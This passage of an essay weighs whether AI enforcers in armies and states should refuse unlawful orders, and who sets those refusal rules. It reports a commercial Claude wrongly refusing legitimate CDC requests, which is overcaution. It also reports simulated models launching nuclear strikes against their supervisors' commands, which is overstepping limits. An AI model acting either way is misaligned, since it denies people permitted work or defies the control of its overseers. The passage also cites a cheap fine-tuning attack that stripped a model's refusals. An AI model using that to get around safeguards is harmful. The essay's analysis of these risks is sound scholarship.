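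The department could also turn to other vendors, so one company's refusal changed who did the work, as it had with Project Maven. Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Still, Anthropic had some leverage because its models were useful. American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, and in April White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws. It is hard for a government to suddenly drop a product it needs, but a supplier has this leverage only while it is ahead of its competitors.

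### Who decides what is lawful?

An AI enforcer that follows the law has to know what the law is, and people disagree about that in a constitutional crisis. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. The constitution gave him that power in some circumstances, but his decree also banned the activities of parliament, which the constitution did not allow. He sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but many moved slowly, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court took another four months to remove Yoon from office.

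An AI system might have judged some of that night's orders correctly. An order to drag members out before they could vote was plainly unlawful, but an order to guard the building could have looked routine. This suggests giving AI enforcers a short list of forbidden acts, such as preventing a legislature from meeting, arresting judges for their rulings or cancelling an election. A short list would be easier to apply and test than a general duty to follow the law, though a careful plotter would look for orders it didn't cover.

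A disputed election would be a harder case. Suppose two candidates each claim to be president, with different courts supporting them. Human officers might split or wait, while copies of one model might all choose the same side. That could prevent a civil war, but the people who trained the model would have had a large part in choosing the president, perhaps years earlier and without meaning to.

The best reason to worry about developers' political power is that they would decide which orders AI enforcers refuse. Even if the models can only refuse, a refusal can decide who governs, as the Egyptian army's did in 2011. A developer could limit its rules to extreme cases and publish them so that others could object before a crisis. A legislature would have a better claim to write the rules, since voters can replace its members.

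### Changing the law or retraining the model

Developers have less control over refusal rules written by a legislature, but a ruler can change them more easily. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, even ones that departed from the constitution. An AI system that obeyed every valid statute might have refused very little after that. Anthropic tries to avoid this problem in its constitution for Claude, which says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. But Anthropic's training then determines what Claude refuses where the law doesn't, so the developer gains power as a model's refusals depart further from the law.

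A ruler could also retrain the model without changing the law. Qi, Zeng and colleagues overcame the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). That model is old, and newer ones may be harder to change. But a government that had a model's parameters could try many methods for as long as it liked.

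Built-in refusals are therefore likely to work best against someone who has not yet taken power. A general planning a coup can't easily ask a company to retrain his robots without explaining why. If he recruits engineers to do it secretly, he adds accomplices who may report him. A ruler who already controls the state can order the retraining openly and punish anyone who objects.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to taking power, but reply that leaders may consider a coup only if they see a clear opportunity. They also think that even powerful people should support safeguards now, while nobody knows who would gain from not having them. A general, for instance, has reason to fear a rival who commands obedient robots. That argument is weaker once one person is clearly ahead, so it matters when safeguards are proposed.

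### When the refusal is wrong

A model that can refuse criminal orders can also refuse lawful ones. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude rejected some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem. The harm would be far greater if an air defence system refused to fire at an incoming missile.

A model that can act independently of orders can also do more than its commander wants. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which researchers tested 12 models in military roles and found that they sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Such simulations are poor evidence of what a real weapon would do, but they are a reason to let AI enforcers decline orders without letting them choose an alternative.

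Even a very accurate model would refuse wrongly far more often than rightly, because manifestly unlawful orders are rare. Suppose an army gives its machines a million orders a year, ten of them manifestly unlawful, and the machines refuse 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. They would refuse about ten orders rightly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about one refusal in a hundred would be justified. For half of the refusals to be justified, the machines could wrongly refuse only about one lawful order in 100,000.

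Commanders who often faced mistaken refusals would demand a way to override them, and a plotter could use the same override. An army could instead require someone outside the chain of command, such as a military judge, to approve each override. With about three refusals a day, a small panel could review them all, though urgent cases in combat would need a faster procedure. The panel's members would then have some of the power that soldiers have now, and a ruler would have a strong reason to choose them himself.
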